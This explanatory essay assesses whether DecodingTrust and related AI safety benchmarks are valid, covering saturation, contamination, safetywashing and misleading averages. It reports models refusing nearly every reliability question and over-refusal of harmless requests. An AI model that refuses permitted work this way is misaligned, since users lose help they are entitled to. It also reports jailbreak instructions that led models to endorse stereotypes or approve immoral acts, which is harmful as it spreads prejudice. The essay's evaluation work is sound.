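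For benchmarks in general, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, compared the top five models on each of 60 language benchmarks. They asked whether the gap between the first score (s₁) and the fifth (s₅) was large compared with the expected error. For a test with n questions:

Error = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] ÷ √n)

Saturation index = exp(−[(s₁ − s₅) ÷ error]²)

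An index near 1 means the top models are indistinguishable. If the first model scores 95% and the fifth scores 93% on 10,000 questions, the index is about 0.70, the start of the "high" band. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks were in that band or above it.

That count depends heavily on the formula's use of the square root of the number of questions, which treats 10,000 questions as if they were 100. With the full 10,000, the index in the example would be almost zero. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the full number, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18.3% remained in the same band. The evidence that some benchmarks are more saturated than others is therefore stronger than the evidence that nearly half are saturated.

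The study covers mainly tests of ability, such as knowledge, reasoning and coding, so it doesn't show how fast safety benchmarks saturate. Saturation rose only modestly with age, from about 43% of benchmarks less than two years old to 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant.

If the stereotype test is valid, saturation can also be good news, because near-perfect scores mean that models now rarely agree with crude stereotypes unless someone pushes them to. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a saturated test can still serve as a coarse filter, because a model that did badly on it would stand out. According to *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), the full text of correct answers still holds information about which model is more capable. That would help less with the stereotype test, where a model only has to agree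 or disagree.

### Contamination

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes several ways test items can reach training data. A developer may collect a benchmark's files from the web, along with blog posts and teaching materials that repeat the questions. Question-and-answer collections used in later training may contain similar items. Some developers may also deliberately train on a test to improve their leaderboard rank.

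All of these problems could affect DecodingTrust. Its prompts have been public since 2023, and it draws on older public datasets, including AdvGLUE, RealToxicityPrompts and ETHICS (a collection of moral judgements).

The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data for the test items. Outsiders can't do this for most commercial models because the developers keep the data secret. But outsiders can compare a model's score on the published items with its score on new or reworded ones. A much lower score on the new or reworded items suggests memorisation.

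Neither check can prove that a model wasn't trained on test material. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases, discussions and fragments of solutions may remain in the training data after a developer removes exact copies of the questions. A model that learned from these may also do well on reworded questions, so its score wouldn't drop.

Training on benchmark items can raise a model's scores substantially. In an experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers trained one copy of a small model on 15,000 clean examples and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of every item in six benchmarks. The contaminated model averaged 53.27% on those benchmarks, 10.8 points above the clean model's 42.47%. The gain was 18 points on one mathematics test and zero on another.

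These were mathematics and science questions, so the result can't be applied directly to DecodingTrust, where the effect would probably vary between perspectives. A model that had memorised the answers in ETHICS would do better on machine ethics. A model that had seen the opening of an offensive text might be more likely to continue it offensively, which would lower its toxicity score. One privacy test prompts the model for email addresses from the published archive of the company Enron, specifically to find out whether it has memorised training data. The case for contamination therefore rests on the benchmark's exposure rather than on a measured rise in its scores.

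Wang and colleagues planned to keep new prompts private to guard against deliberate training on the test. For example, they would have a language model continue existing toxic sentences and would use the continuations as new prompts.

This would stop a developer from memorising the test. But prompts derived from published sentences may be so similar to the originals that training on the old set helps with the new one. New prompts also make it harder to compare a model with those tested on the earlier prompts. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between 56 public benchmarks and four private ones. That is weak evidence against the plan, because only four of the benchmarks were private and a test can saturate without contamination.

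### What a perfect score can mean

The fairness results give the clearest reason to doubt construct validity, because a model that gives everybody the same answer scores 100. Four small models (Llama 2, MPT, Falcon and RedPajama) scored 100, while GPT-4 scored 63.67.

Some of the four models may well have given the same answer every time, though the published table omits their accuracy. All four had a gap of exactly zero in all three settings, which would be remarkable if they were weighing each person's details. The machine-ethics results suggest the same about MPT and RedPajama. Without worked examples, they judged 51% and 54% of everyday actions correctly, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the team added jailbreaks, MPT judged every immoral action acceptable, and RedPajama 99% of them.

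Desai and colleagues tested the fairness score directly. They measured how closely its ranking of models matched the rankings from other benchmarks, ignoring whether the match was positive or negative:

Relabelling statistic = average correlation with knowledge tests − average correlation with bias tests

The result was 0.14 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.24), so the fairness score was more closely related to knowledge than to other measures of bias. It was also 0.14 when the researchers analysed older and newer models separately. Models that scored higher on knowledge tended to have lower fairness scores.

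Desai and colleagues suggest that a knowledgeable model has learned how income differs between groups and reproduces those differences. Weak models that give everyone the same answer would produce the same negative relationship, and the study doesn't separate the two explanations. It also doesn't show that the low scores are harmless. A model that uses its knowledge of inequality to judge individuals could still treat them unfairly.

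The bias tests may themselves be a poor standard of comparison, since their results often conflict. Scores for race and gender on the same benchmark were much more similar than scores for gender on two different benchmarks. This suggests that the design of a bias test affects the ranking more than the group it covers does.

The reliability score has a similar weakness, because a model that refuses every question gets full marks. Llama 2 scored 99.81 on this part of the benchmark, ahead of GPT-4's 95.63. On a separate set of knowledge questions with worked examples, Llama 2 was right only 37.9% of the time. If it was about as accurate on the reliability questions, it must have refused roughly 99.7% of them to score so highly. Refusing is reasonable when questions concern events after a model's training, but this part of the test has no questions that the model should be able to answer, so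 it can't distinguish a model that refuses only what it can't answer from one that refuses everything. The effect on the overall out-of-distribution score is limited, because reliability makes up only a quarter of it and the other three parts reward accuracy. GPT-4 led Llama 2 on that overall score by 87.55 to 75.65.

The toxicity score depends entirely on Perspective API, which estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic, not how much harm the text would do. Politely worded prejudice could get a low rating, and a text that quotes an insult to condemn it could get a high one. The same text may get a different rating if the owner retrains the tool. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* makes the general point that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm.

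### What an average hides

These problems affect overall rankings too. The table below gives three averages of the 2023 scores for each of the three leading models. The first weights all eight perspectives equally, and the second leaves out fairness. The third includes all eight but uses only the results under the ordinary system prompt for toxicity and stereotype bias.

| Model | All eight perspectives | Without fairness | Ordinary prompts for toxicity and stereotypes |
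|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 74.7 | 71.1 | 74.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.5 | 71.7 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4 | 69.2 | 70.0 | 76.3 |

Llama 2 comes first on the plain average, largely because of a perfect fairness score that may mean very little. Without fairness, GPT-3.5 leads and less than two points separate all three models. With ordinary prompts, Llama 2 drops to last. The right weights depend on how someone plans to use the model, so no single average is correct. A bank screening loan applications would care much more about fairness and accuracy than about whether a model can be prompted to swear.

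### Safety or general ability?

A safety score can also rise because a model has become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often this happens. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into one capability score per model, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then compared how the models ranked on that score and on various safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are the same, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

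The researchers tested only parts of DecodingTrust: two older datasets it uses and AdvGLUE++, the set of altered texts it introduced.

| Test | Connection with DecodingTrust | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Source of its standard moral questions | 82.2% |
| AdvGLUE | Older robustness test that it uses | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Robustness test that its authors created | 45.8% |
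| Three kinds of jailbreak | Similar method, different prompts | −28.4% to −42.8% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A buyer therefore learns little from ETHICS that a general-knowledge test would not show. AdvGLUE++ has a lower correlation with capability, but Ren and colleagues still found it to be above their 40% cutoff for a low correlation. They also found a correlation of 61.7% for the unaltered language tasks, and concluded that the alterations hadn't meaningfully separated robustness from ability.

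About half of the safety benchmarks in the study were strongly correlated with capability. They can still be useful, because a model that can't recognise an immoral act may be dangerous. But a developer could present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a test is good, because random scores would also have a low correlation.

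Weak evidence of validity is common across the field. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. The review concerns benchmarks in general, but DecodingTrust's main table of scores also lacks margins of error, so it is hard to know whether a gap such as the three points between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on adversarial demonstrations is meaningful.

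One recommendation in Bean and colleagues' review is to measure the parts of a broad quality separately, and DecodingTrust does this by giving eight scores instead of one.

### Failures that separate tests can reveal

The best defence of DecodingTrust is that it can reveal a specific failure even if no overall score is valid. GPT-4's fall from 99 to 40 on the stereotype test shows that a particular instruction made it agree with prejudiced statements. This failure would not have been visible in an average score or with an ordinary prompt. A developer can learn from it and try to fix it without a complete definition of trustworthiness.

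Ren and colleagues' jailbreak results support this defence. More capable models were slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks, so the tests were measuring something besides ability. The tests used requests from HarmBench, a benchmark that Li co-authored.

The defence is stronger for low scores than for high ones. A model that produces offensive text has failed under any scoring rule, but a model with a perfect score may just be refusing or ignoring the question. Llama 2's stereotype score rose from 93 under the ordinary prompt to 100 under both of the more permissive ones. The suspicious instructions may have made it more cautious, and the test counts any response other than agreement as a success.

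Excessive caution makes a model less useful. Desai and colleagues found that models which refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The average correlation between the two kinds of score was −0.42. DecodingTrust's successor for agents partly addresses this by including ordinary tasks and checking what the agent actually did.

Even an accurate failure rate says little about risk unless someone also knows how often the situation arises. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* illustrates this with AIR-Bench results for Claude 3 Haiku and a collection of real chatbot conversations:

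Estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in that category

The model refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. Self-harm made up 0.05% of real requests and sexual content 5.93%. The paper's formula gives about one unrefused self-harm request in every 91,000 real requests and one unrefused sexual request in every 111. The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't match the formula. The refusal rates differ by 13 percentage points, but the estimated exposure differs by a factor of about 800. The calculation leaves out severity, and one harmful answer about self-harm could matter more than hundreds of sexual ones.
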